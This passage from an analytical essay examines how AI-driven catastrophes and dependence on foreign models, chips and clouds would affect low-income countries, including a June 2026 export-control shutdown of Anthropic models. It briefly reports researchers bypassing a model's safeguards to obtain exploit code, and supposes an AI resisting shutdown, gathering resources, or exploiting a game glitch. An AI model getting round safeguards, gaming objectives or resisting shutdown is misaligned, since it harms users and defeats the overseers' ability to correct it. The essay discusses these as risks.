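| Middle-income | 9% | 1.08% | 2% |
| Low-income | 3% | 0.49% | 2% |

The low-income country has the lowest death rate from the first virus and ties for the highest from the second, although its hospitals are equally bad in both cases. The 1918 influenza was unusually deadly to young adults. We have no reason to expect an engineered pathogen to spare the young, so COVID-19 offers little reassurance to low-income countries.

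### Late vaccines

A poor country that gets through the first months of a pandemic may still wait a long time for a vaccine. Watson and co-authors (2022) modelled the first year of COVID-19 vaccination and estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease, or 19.8 million counting all excess deaths. They also estimated that nearly 600,000 more people would have lived if every country had vaccinated 40% of its population by the end of 2021, the World Health Organization's target.

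That is a terrible number, but it is small next to the number of lives vaccines saved, probably partly because poor countries have young populations. In Sierra Leone, only about 14% of people had received a vaccine by April 2022, and by then most people there had caught the virus. The same delay would kill far more people if the disease were as dangerous to 25-year-olds as COVID-19 was to old people.

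The delay was also predictable. Oshitani and colleagues warned in 2008 that rich countries made most influenza vaccines and would probably supply themselves first. Some developing countries were already refusing to share virus samples for this reason, which made it harder for everyone to prepare for a pandemic. AI may speed up vaccine design, but a country without a vaccine factory or a supply contract would still have to wait for doses.

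### Large cyberattacks

AI can find flaws in software and run many attacks at once. The International AI Safety Report for 2026 describes an AI agent that placed among the top 5% of teams in a major hacking competition, and models have improved a good deal since then.

A large attack would probably do less direct damage in a low-income country. A clinic that keeps its notes on paper can keep treating patients when the network fails, and a farmer can still harvest maize. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable industries overall. They put agriculture, which employs much of the workforce in poor countries, near the bottom because it uses little AI. This protection will therefore shrink as AI spreads.

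Poor countries have fewer digital systems to attack than rich ones, but some depend heavily on mobile money. Where many people have no bank account and keep their savings on their phones, a week-long failure of the main payment service could leave families unable to buy food. A poor country may have one dominant service and few people who know how to repair it, while rich countries usually have several banks, cash machines and engineers who can restore a network.

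Cyberattacks elsewhere can also harm poor countries. If hackers shut down a large port or shipping company, fuel and fertiliser arrive late even in countries whose own computers still work. I still expect a big cyberattack to cause larger financial losses in rich countries, including as a share of income, but deaths are harder to guess.

### War and famine

Many poor countries are already at war, so AI-assisted weapons could be used there in existing conflicts. Abungu and colleagues cite a count of about 31 conflicts in Africa in 2020 that involved a government. They argue that autonomous weapons would make wars more frequent, because a leader who loses drones instead of soldiers faces less anger at home. Small groups could also carry out attacks that once required an army, and it would be harder to tell who was responsible.

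Abungu and colleagues argue that armed groups in poor countries can get weapons from foreign backers or smugglers even if they lack the expertise or computing power to build them, and that prices will fall, as they did for drones. This seems right. Fighters in Sudan, for example, can use drones supplied by a foreign government without being able to train a frontier model.

It is less clear how many extra people AI would kill. Armies and militias already kill many civilians with rifles, artillery and hunger, and we should attribute to AI only the deaths that wouldn't have happened without it. Abungu and colleagues give good examples of drones and AI in recent wars, but these don't show that the technology made those wars deadlier. People who wanted to spare civilians could even use more accurate weapons to do so, but I doubt that this would be the usual outcome in a civil war where one side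 is trying to drive the other out.

Abungu and colleagues also worry that automated military systems could misread a situation and set off a rapid series of attacks and counterattacks. If this happened between nuclear powers, it could kill people far from the fighting. Xia and co-authors (2022) modelled how food supplies would change if soot from burning cities blocked sunlight. They estimated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion, mostly through famine.

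A country's risk of famine would depend on its climate and its dependence on food imports as well as its income. The worst crop losses would be in cooler countries far from the equator, including the United States and Russia. A tropical country that grows its own food would lose a smaller share of its harvest than Canada would. But exporters would probably keep their remaining grain, so countries in Africa and the Middle East that import their food would face serious shortages. Yemen, a low-income country that buys most of its wheat abroad, is very exposed to a war it has no part in.

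### Dictatorship

Abungu and colleagues' argument that AI could make repression easier is among their stronger ones. An autocrat has to rely on soldiers and police who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may overthrow him. AI systems that obeyed him would do neither, and they could read messages and watch cameras all day at little cost. Independent courts, a free press and a working privacy law would give people some way to resist, but many poor countries have weak versions of these protections or none.

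Police in Uganda, a low-income country, already use facial-recognition cameras and have credited them with helping to arrest more than 836 suspects, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). Activists there fear that the government will use the cameras against its opponents.

A lack of data might give people some protection from surveillance, since a government that can't produce monthly counts of deaths would struggle to keep track of its whole population. But it can still do a lot of damage by following only a few thousand journalists, organisers and opposition politicians, most of whom live in cities and carry phones.

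Abungu and colleagues also note that about 25 of 45 African countries had one-party or military rule between 1960 and 1980, and they think officials with repressive predecessors are more likely to repress people themselves. Many of those countries later became more democratic, though, so this history doesn't show that repression will return. The greater worry is that AI could make the next such government much harder to remove.

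A pause in frontier training would do little about most of this, because cameras, face recognition and drones already work. More capable AI would mainly add the ability to read and act on everything the cameras and phones collect.

### Manipulation and culture

AI systems could become very good at persuading people, especially once they know a lot about each user. Abungu and colleagues argue that people in the Global South would be easier to manipulate because they trust technology more and have less schooling. Their adult literacy figures, 66% in Sub-Saharan Africa and 89% worldwide, are plausible but come from a safari company's charitable foundation. They also rely on a study linking education to disbelief in scientific misinformation, but educated people may be no better at resisting a chatbot that befriends them over several months.

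People in low-income countries use AI much less than people elsewhere, which limits the harm chatbots can do to them directly. But they are still exposed to content that others make with AI. Segun and colleagues describe altered audio clips that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election. They also describe ChatGPT accounts that were used to write comments and articles meant to influence Ghana's presidential election. OpenAI later closed those accounts.

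False stories could also make other disasters worse. During Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo, rumours led people to refuse treatment and attack health workers. If AI-generated rumours spread during an engineered pandemic, people might refuse a vaccine that had taken a year to reach them.

The harm to culture is more gradual. Companies train language models mostly on internet text, which over-represents rich countries, and then adjust them using human judgments or written principles that carry their own cultural assumptions. Abungu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave much more secular answers than GPT-3, apparently because of this adjustment. They fear that people who rely on such systems for work and schooling will gradually adopt the values built into them.

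They also argue that adapting a model to local data would do little to change its basic outlook. This seems too pessimistic, since developers can change a good deal about how an open-weight model answers, although a model fluent in Swahili could still give answers that reflect Californian views. In any case, the harm depends on people using AI, so a country that gets AI late is less exposed to that harm, even though getting it late is usually seen as a disadvantage.

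### Loss of control short of extinction

An AI system with the wrong goals might resist shutdown, or gather money and computing power to pursue those goals. Abungu and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from small cases, such as an AI that wins a game by exploiting a glitch instead of playing well. The International AI Safety Report for 2026 judged that the systems it assessed, which are now nearly a year old, lacked the abilities needed for a serious loss of control but were improving in them.

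There is no past disaster to use as a guide to how an AI catastrophe would affect poor countries. There are two weak reasons to expect the damage to start outside low-income countries. An AI trying to acquire computing power, electricity and money would find most of them in rich countries and China, and low-income countries would have fewer automated systems for it to take over.

If people lost control of an AI, the damage might not stay in the country where it began. Governments might switch off data centres or cut parts of the internet to regain control, and a clinic in Malawi that relied on a remote model would lose it. If the struggle to regain control interrupted trade for months, countries that import fuel and medicine would run short. If an AI released a pathogen or started a war, poor countries would be exposed in the same way as if a person had done it. I don't think we can rank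 countries' exposure any further without knowing what the AI would do.

### How resilient poor countries are

Michael Osterholm, who directs the University of Minnesota centre that publishes CIDRAP News, disputed the idea that only developing countries would suffer badly in a severe pandemic. Rich economies rely on just-in-time deliveries, their hospitals have almost no spare beds, and they import about 80% of their medicines. People in poor countries may cope better with food shortages because more of them know how to grow food.

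This argument is fairly convincing about food, at least for farming families in peaceful areas. It is less convincing for Sudan, where fighting can keep farmers from their fields, or for a city where people buy all their food. It is also not very convincing about medicine, because low-income countries import drugs too, and often have too few even in a normal year.

Recovery from COVID-19 gives Osterholm some support. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), many lower-income regions had returned to their pre-pandemic life expectancy or passed it by 2023, while many richer countries still hadn't. But COVID-19 mostly killed old people, so the difference may be due more to poorer regions' younger populations than to their resilience.

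### How far African governments have prepared

Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the African countries they looked at had taken any concrete action on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. A rule about accurate software in government offices might count as such action, even if it did nothing about catastrophes. Africa had teams that respond to computer security incidents, but no AI safety institute like those that Britain, the United States, Japan and several others had set up. Segun and colleagues want the African Union to help create such an institute, an annual forum, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

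Governments in the Global South have become somewhat more active in regulating AI since December 2024, when Abungu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no regulator there that had investigated its use. The Philippines, for example, blocked Grok. But among low-income countries, only Rwanda had even published an AI strategy by mid-2026.

Although an African institute couldn't prevent an accident at a company in California, it could check whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Hausa, and tell the company if it doesn't. It could also advise governments on which AI systems to keep out of power stations and payment networks until somebody has tested them.

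Much of the most useful preparation has nothing to do with AI. Oshitani and colleagues suggest that poor countries may get more from stockpiling masks, gloves and antibiotics than from buying expensive antiviral drugs. These supplies would help in an epidemic whatever its origin. Better death records would also help, because a government that doesn't know what its people normally die of could take weeks longer to notice a new disease. WHO reported in 2026 that nearly a third of countries had never sent it any data on causes of death.

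## Dependence on models, chips and clouds owned abroad

Dependence means relying on models, chips or data centres that others own and can withdraw, reprice or change. A health ministry in a poor country, for example, can't put a chatbot in its clinics unless someone abroad supplies the model. Dependence matters to both of the claims about poor countries. Importing AI is by far their cheapest route to its benefits, and Gill urges them to hurry. But the more their clinics and tax offices rely on imported AI, the more harm the owner, or the owner's government, can do by cutting it off.

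### Who controls each layer

The World Bank describes AI as a stack of five layers: hardware, infrastructure such as data centres, data, models, and the applications people use.

A handful of companies control the hardware. The American firms Nvidia and AMD design most of the chips used to train AI models. TSMC in Taiwan is the leading chip manufacturer. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, and each machine costs $220 million or more. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2018.

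Some low-income countries supply raw materials for this hardware. In 2025, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda together mined 68% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in parts of advanced chips. The World Bank thinks that supplying raw materials rarely gives developing countries leverage, because most can't process what they mine. Guinea, for example, has the largest reserves of bauxite, the ore that yields gallium for fast chips, but China produces 99% of the world's gallium.

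Data centres are concentrated too. The World Bank projects that five American companies will invest about $775 billion in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. African countries have about 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor* (Vota, 2026).

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses Lehdonvirta and co-authors' (2024) distinction between the "Compute North", countries that host advanced AI chips, and the "Compute South", countries that have to rent access to them. Host countries have priority in using the chips and can make laws about what happens on them. A government that rents can ban an app at home, but it can't send an inspector to the building where the model runs or order the operator to keep it running. Even a host country may not control the chips if a foreign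 company owns them. Vota points out that a US statute lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever the servers are.

Countries have more choice among models that are less advanced than the leading American and Chinese ones. At least 94 companies developed more than 250 general-purpose models between 2018 and 2024, over half of them under some kind of open licence.

Poor countries have more control over AI applications than over the models, chips and clouds behind them. The World Bank gives the hypothetical example of a programmer in São Paulo who builds an app that identifies crop diseases. She uses an American model to write the code, a French one for her reports and a Chinese one inside the app, which runs on rented servers. She owns the app but could lose access to any of these models or to the servers.

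Predictive AI needs much less of the stack of models, chips and clouds, sometimes only a laptop, free software and local data. Many of the tools that have worked best in poor countries are predictive, so they are among the hardest for a foreign government to switch off if they run on local machines and don't need a licence that somebody can refuse to renew.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

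Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company an export-control order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Its other models kept running. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

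The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same code.

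On this evidence, the order was a false alarm, but the evidence comes from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion. Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts.

American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the government let about 100 of those that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That is a normal aim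 for an American official, but it protects foreign users only where their interests match America's.

Switching to another American company wouldn't necessarily have helped. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

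### What users in developing countries lost

Most users in developing countries probably didn't lose much, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. *America Switched Off My AI* (khanmjk, 2026) describes how a software developer in Cape Town used it to trace wrong currency figures through a company's data, a job that Anthropic's older Opus model had struggled with. When Fable became unavailable, the developer went back to Opus, which got about 98% of the way through a difficult test program. The developer's main complaint was that it was unfair for a customer who paid the same price as an American to lose the best model because of nationality.

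India is Anthropic's second-largest market, so more people lost access there. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that the order came a day after Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian technology company, announced plans to train 50,000 employees on Anthropic's models. Those employees could still have trained on the older models.

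Vota writes that African ministries, start-ups and clinics were beginning to build on the service that the order switched off. Few of them can have built much on Fable 5 itself in three days, especially at $50 per million tokens of output, the price given by Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

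Limits on Mythos may have mattered more, because it is used in cyber-defence. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that three Indian payment companies were asking to test an earlier version on their own systems. Institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually got access, according to Gordon.

The loss from a future withdrawal would depend on how much a country relied on the model. Having a substitute ready would matter much more than whether it was quite as good. In the hypothetical country from the discussion of delay, an AI adviser already in use would prevent five treatment failures per 1,000 clinic visits, or 10,000 a year. A 19-day shutdown like the one in June would then cause about 520 extra failures. If the clinics could switch the same day to an older model that prevents four failures per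 1,000 visits, there would be about 100. If the ministry took a year to find and test a replacement, there would be 10,000.

### Price rises, altered models and shared failures

A supplier can harm its customers without cutting off their access. Once they have built their work around a model and switching would be expensive, the owner can raise its price. The owner can also change a model without changing its name. When Fable 5 returned in July, it blocked more harmless programming requests than it had in June because of a new filter. Anthropic announced this, and users get a notice when the filter blocks a request. A less careful company could change how its model answers medical questions without telling anyone.

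The Nairobi researchers tested an adviser built on GPT-4o. If the supplier of a similar tool changes the underlying model, a ministry no longer knows whether the trial results apply. It can hardly repeat a trial of nearly 10,000 patients after every update.

The owner also decides which languages and illnesses get attention. Vota cites a review that found only about 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages have meaningful support. Irwin and colleagues note that the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Since companies charge by the token, some people may pay more for worse answers. Medical tools can also be poorly suited to where they are used, as with the Nigerian tool that Gill cites as a warning.

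If clinics in 30 countries use the same model, they share its mistakes. The model could fail to detect an early sign of a new disease in all 30, and an outage would affect them all at once. Doctors also make mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one at the same time. Heavy use of a single model could therefore increase a poor country's exposure to catastrophe even without an attack.

### Open-weight models

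A country can reduce its dependence most cheaply by using open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them. Many of the best are Chinese. Gordon reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, about a fourteenth of the price of Fable 5, and that DeepSeek estimated it was three to six months behind the frontier. A clinic could easily accept that lag, since even a model six months behind is much newer than the GPT-4o the Nairobi clinics used.

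The World Bank notes that running a large open model for many users requires either a data centre, with chips that the major powers control, or a rented cloud service. A country that uses such a model therefore does not depend on the model's owner, but it still depends on whoever controls the chips or the cloud service. An open model small enough to run on a health worker's phone needs neither a data centre nor a cloud service.

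Open weights also don't guarantee a supply of new models. The share of notable models released with open weights has been falling since 2020, and Chinese companies could stop releasing theirs, by choice or because their government forbids it. American companies accuse Chinese developers of training models on the output of American ones. If the accusation is true, restrictions on American models could slow the Chinese alternatives too.

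At a forum in Cairo, former Egyptian prime minister Essam Sharaf warned that AI could deepen the Global South's reliance on outside software, data and computing power. His remarks appear in *China provides practical pathway for Global South countries to seize opportunities* (2026), an article from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times that mostly promotes Chinese open models. His warning also applies to those models, though less strongly than to models that people can only rent.

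Open weights are also dangerous because they cannot be withdrawn. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was among the models that could write the same exploit as Fable 5. The US government could get Fable switched off worldwide in a day, but it cannot remove an open model from computers that already hold a copy. This hardly matters for one minor software flaw, but it would be a serious problem if an open model could help someone make a pathogen. People in poor countries would be among the most vulnerable.

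Poor countries can benefit from open models without some of the capabilities that make those models dangerous. A farmer who wants advice in Hausa, for example, doesn't need a model that knows virology. Poor countries would lose little if developers tested their most capable models for longer before publishing the weights, as long as they kept publishing smaller and older ones. This arrangement would become harder to sustain if small models also gained dangerous abilities, which may happen as developers learn to get more out of the same computing power.

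### Regional models

Local developers can also build models for languages that big companies neglect. InkubaLM, the African model that covers five languages, has 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is few enough to run without a giant data centre. Sarvam, an Indian company, has released open models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. Masakhane, a network of African researchers, has produced translation tests for more than 30 African languages without any government budget, according to Vota.

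These projects still depend on foreign hardware. Lelapa, the company behind InkubaLM, rents chips overseas and works during Silicon Valley's night to get time on them. But Vota thinks owning the model changes the kind of risk. Lelapa could lose the chance to train a better version, but no one could take away the version its users already have. A country can plan for slower improvement more easily than for a sudden shutdown.

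This argument is convincing for tasks a small model does well, such as translating or sorting messages, but less so for medical advice, where a model of InkubaLM's size is unlikely to perform nearly as well as the large ones. Southeast Asia's SEA-LION had the backing of Singapore, a rich country with its own national AI programme. Africa has no equally rich sponsor, so its governments would probably have to share the cost.

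### Whether to build at home

Many governments want AI sovereignty, which usually means owning or controlling the chips, data centres and models their country relies on. The June shutdown strengthened the case for it. Nolan (2026) writes in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that it confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". In India, Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the technology company Infosys, called for a sovereign AI fund of about $5 billion a year.

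These sums would be enormous for a low-income country of 20 million people, even one at the top of the income group.

| Item | Cost | Share of that country's annual income |
|---|---|---|
| One ASML machine for the most advanced chips | $220 million | 1% |
| India's existing AI programme | $1.25 billion | 5% |
| One year of Pai's proposed fund | $5 billion | 22% |
| Hardware for xAI's Colossus, the most expensive AI supercomputer in mid-2025 | $7 billion | 30% |

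Grigorian argued against such spending in November 2026, partly because of debt and partly because governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policy poorly. Grigorian recommended that they instead improve governance and help businesses use existing AI. A low-income government that spent 5% of national income on chips would have to cut other spending, perhaps on the nurses who were supposed to use the AI.

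The World Bank adds that spending on national AI infrastructure often fails to make a country independent. A national data centre still needs foreign chips and software, and if a foreign company runs it, that company's home government may be able to demand the data. Residents may also object to nearby data centres, as they have in Johor, Malaysia. AI is cheaper at scale, so each country pays more if every country builds its own version. The higher costs hurt small countries most, while the big suppliers continue to sell chips to every country.

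Defenders of sovereignty can reply that a domestic fallback is a form of insurance, which can seem wasteful when nothing goes wrong. It also gives a country bargaining power, because a supplier has less reason to raise prices for a customer who can leave. Countries also learn by building, and one that only rents may never acquire the same skills. Malaysia spent decades assembling, testing and making simpler chips before one of its companies launched an advanced AI chip in 2025.

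These are good arguments for India, which can spread the cost of sovereignty over 1.4 billion people. They don't help Malawi much, because it can't afford that cost. Grigorian shows that sovereignty is expensive, but that doesn't make dependence any safer. Low-income countries still need some protection, and the cheaper kinds don't require them to have their own supercomputer. Sridhar Vembu, the founder of the Indian software company Zoho, responded to the shutdown by recommending smaller and open models, including Chinese ones.

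### Buying from several suppliers

The World Bank recommends a middle path in which governments buy from several suppliers in each layer, make sure the parts are interchangeable, use open models where they can, and join with other countries to bargain. Brookings (2026) calls a similar approach "managed interdependence" and advises governments to begin by mapping what they depend on in each layer.

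Switching suppliers is difficult. The Cape Town developer had built a router, software for switching between companies' models, but had never finished the work needed to switch smoothly. khanmjk explains that supporting every supplier equally adds complexity and makes it harder to use any one of them well. Even a finished router couldn't have made the replacement model as capable as Fable 5.

A health ministry would therefore have to test its second model on real cases in local languages, and test it again whenever either model changed. It would also need to keep patient records in a format that works with both models. This costs far less than a data centre, but it takes skilled staff, whom governments in low-income countries find hard to hire.

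The suppliers should also be in different countries, because a single order from Washington could cut off access to two American models at once. Keeping a downloaded Chinese model as a backup to an American one would be safer. However, the World Bank warns that mixing technologies from rival powers can create technical problems and expose a country to conflicting rules. A government that depends on one of those powers for trade or defence may also feel pressure to choose a side.

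Small countries could share some of this work. Vota proposes that African governments pool their demand for cheap devices and pay jointly for open models and language data, since 20 ministers negotiating together can get better terms than one. The governments could also ask suppliers for notice before withdrawing or changing a model, and for the right to use the old version until then. Such a contract would protect clinics when a company withdraws or changes a model for commercial reasons, but it couldn't have kept Fable 5 running after the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

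## What poor countries say about AI, and how much say they have

There is no sign that the US Commerce Department consulted any foreign government before it sent the letter that shut down Fable 5 in June 2026. Many of those governments had been going to international meetings about AI for three years, so the number of meetings a country attends is a poor guide to how much say it has.

Suppose Malawi's health minister goes to an AI summit. If she listens and signs the final text, she has attended. If the text asks companies to give notice before they withdraw a model, and it does so because she argued for it, she has influenced the outcome, which is what voice means. If no company can launch a model in Malawi until her government agrees, the government can give or refuse its consent. Many countries attend without influencing anything, and a country can improve a rule that it would still have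 rejected. (Whether AI companies need anyone's consent is a moral question, which a count of meetings can't answer.)

Influence is much harder to measure than attendance, because we would have to know how the text would have differed if the minister had not attended.

### Who gets a seat

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed its declaration. Three of the countries were African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), and Rwanda was the only low-income signatory. At Seoul in May 2024, ten countries, all rich, signed the main declaration, although the three African countries joined a broader statement by ministers. About 60 countries signed in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a developing country, and the World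 Bank counts 89 signatures on the summit's declaration.

As more developing countries joined the AI summits, the hosts gave catastrophic risk less prominence. Britain called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, and the Bletchley declaration stressed the urgency of governing frontier AI. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and India chose AI Impact Summit. The host chooses the theme, so this doesn't show that the newcomers caused the change. But choosing the theme is a form of influence, and India had that influence as a developing country in 2026.

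In 2024 a United Nations (UN) advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN system. They included principles agreed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the G20, the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, and a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven. According to the World Bank, 118 countries had joined none.

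| UN regional group | Countries | Countries in none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

Rwanda, through Bletchley, appears to be the only low-income country in any of them.

These figures somewhat exaggerate the exclusion. Several of the initiatives came from groups such as the G7 and the OECD, which most countries have never belonged to. The count also leaves out membership through a bloc. The African Union has endorsed the G20's principles, and if that counted for each of its members, the number of countries in none of the seven would fall from 118 to 70. But a seat shared among more than 50 governments gives Malawi very little influence. The figures also predate the New Delhi summit.

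Technical committees may matter more than summits, though they get less attention. They have published or are drafting over 800 voluntary AI standards, which help define what "safe" or "fair" means in tests of AI systems. Only a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards are from developing countries. Taking part requires specialist staff who can follow the work for a long time, and companies can afford far more of them than a poor country such as Malawi can.

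Governments can also give up influence over AI in trade agreements. Many digital trade agreements limit a government's right to see a company's source code, which makes it harder to check how an AI system works. African countries avoided this in their continental free-trade agreement, whose digital protocol lets regulators inspect algorithms when the public interest requires it.

African governments have the most influence over texts they write themselves. In Kigali in April 2025, 49 of them and the African Union endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which emphasises safeguards for dignity, rights, freedoms and the environment. The declaration is not binding, and even if it were, it would give them little power over a company in California.

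### What the United Nations meetings produced

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts from all five UN regions, a far better spread than at Bletchley, but they serve in a personal capacity, so a Kenyan member doesn't represent Kenya. In its preliminary report, published in July 2026, the panel recognised that governments need evidence before they make big decisions about AI, but that it may be too late to act by the time they have it. Governments therefore have to choose between risking false alarms and risking missed dangers. The panel can influence how they think about that choice, but it can't tell them what to do.

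Every government could take part in the Global Dialogue when it met in Geneva the same month. The General Assembly designed the meeting to end with a summary by its co-chairs, so governments did not have to agree on anything. That made it easy for all sides to attend, but it also meant that poor countries had no text to negotiate.

In September the UN Security Council held a session on AI, with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the speakers. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, said that developing countries shouldn't simply receive standards they had too little part in writing, and that AI shouldn't reproduce the economic imbalances of earlier decades. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who chaired the debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks, and who is accountable when it does harm. He said the number of delegations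 raising AI at the UN had grown from five in 2022 to 128 in 2026.

That is an enormous rise in interest, but Dunya News reports only speeches, not decisions. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, compared the debate to the one on climate change and said developing countries should have an equal voice in both. President Trump dismissed concerns about AI's risks as a "hoax". If the United States, which has the most frontier AI companies, doesn't accept that there is a problem, a fairer discussion at the UN can't do much to change what those companies build.

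### Rival offers from Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have both sought support among developing countries. In March 2024 the United States led a General Assembly resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, which more than 120 countries co-sponsored. In July, China led one on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, with more than 140 co-sponsors. The Assembly adopted both without a vote, and neither is binding.

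The American resolution covered safety as well as access, while the Chinese one focused on access and called for an open, non-discriminatory business environment. A government could support both without giving anything up, so the lists of sponsors are weak evidence of which one it preferred.

A year later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's experience and products with the Global South. Poor countries could gain a good deal from the organization, especially if it helped them run open-weight models. But they might have little say in it if China supplied the technology and most of the money, and they might have no more influence over safety at Chinese companies than they have at American ones.

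Because the two powers compete, a poor country that both want to win over can ask each for better terms. So far the terms offered have hardly dealt with how companies test frontier models. They have mostly covered training, equipment and investment, perhaps because these are what poor countries ask for.

### What African governments say they want

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, examined how African governments talk about AI. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements from 2023 to 2026, by ten governments and the African Union. They also read the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union's continental strategy. (Their introduction mentions twelve countries, but they name and rate thirteen.)

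They read each document in full and rated it by their own judgement, because there were too few for a computer to sort reliably. They rated the strategies on tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and how specific the plans were. They used speeches to sort governments into three groups: "Development Champions", who talk mainly about growth, "Governance Advocates", who put more weight on ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers", who combine the two.

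Iluobe and Selvan also distinguish "proximate" risks from "structural" ones. Proximate risks come from systems already in use and include disinformation, biased algorithms, surveillance and cybercrime. Structural risks are longer-term and include a few companies or states gaining too much power, the loss of democratic control, and advanced AI pursuing goals that harm people.

All thirteen strategies got the top rating for emphasis on development. Nigeria connects AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a hub for the continent. Ratings for attention to safety varied. The six strategies from Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia rated low, and only those from Morocco and Nigeria rated high.

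When governments did discuss risk, they nearly always discussed proximate risks. Kenya's strategy covers job losses, the power of technology platforms and foreign companies' use of African data. Nigeria's has a formal system for assessing and classifying risks. Iluobe and Selvan found hardly any sustained discussion of structural risks. Morocco put the most emphasis on the dangers of advanced AI.

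The table compares the safety ratings for the ten countries whose speeches they studied. The income groups are the World Bank's for 2025–26.

| Country | Income group | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Upper-middle | Medium | Medium-high |
| Morocco | Lower-middle | High | High |
| Kenya | Lower-middle | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Nigeria | Lower-middle | High | Medium |
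| Ghana | Lower-middle | Medium-high | Medium |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Lower-middle | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Lower-middle | Low | Low |
| Ethiopia | Not classified | Medium-high | Low |
| Rwanda | Low | Medium-high | Medium |
| Uganda | Low | No strategy studied | Low |

Four governments paid more attention to safety in their strategies than in their speeches, and only South Africa did the reverse. The gap is widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said his country's "slumber" worried him more than AI. Officials may write strategies partly for foreign donors and experts, while a prime minister speaks to voters and investors. If so, the speeches are probably the better guide to what governments care about. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies tend to promise more than governments can carry out.

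The study has several weaknesses. It covers only 35 documents, about three for each government, and some of these were for occasions where speakers are expected to be optimistic and are unlikely to discuss human extinction. Iluobe and Selvan left out some material because of language and translation problems, and they don't report whether two people rated the documents independently. Their categories also have no obvious place for a pandemic that somebody starts with AI's help, one of the AI disasters most likely to reach a poor country.

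The study has no comparison group either. If ministers in Italy or Canada also talk mostly about growth and disinformation, the neglect of long-run risk isn't particular to Africa. Iluobe and Selvan accept that Africa isn't unique in putting adoption first, but they think weak regulators and few seats in global forums make that priority more dangerous there.

### Thirteen strategies and one low-income country

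The thirteen strategies are consistent with the World Bank's statement, which the Rwandan news site KT Press also reported, that Rwanda is the only low-income country to have published one. Of the other twelve countries, eleven are middle-income, and the Bank left the twelfth, Ethiopia, out of its income groups for 2025–26.

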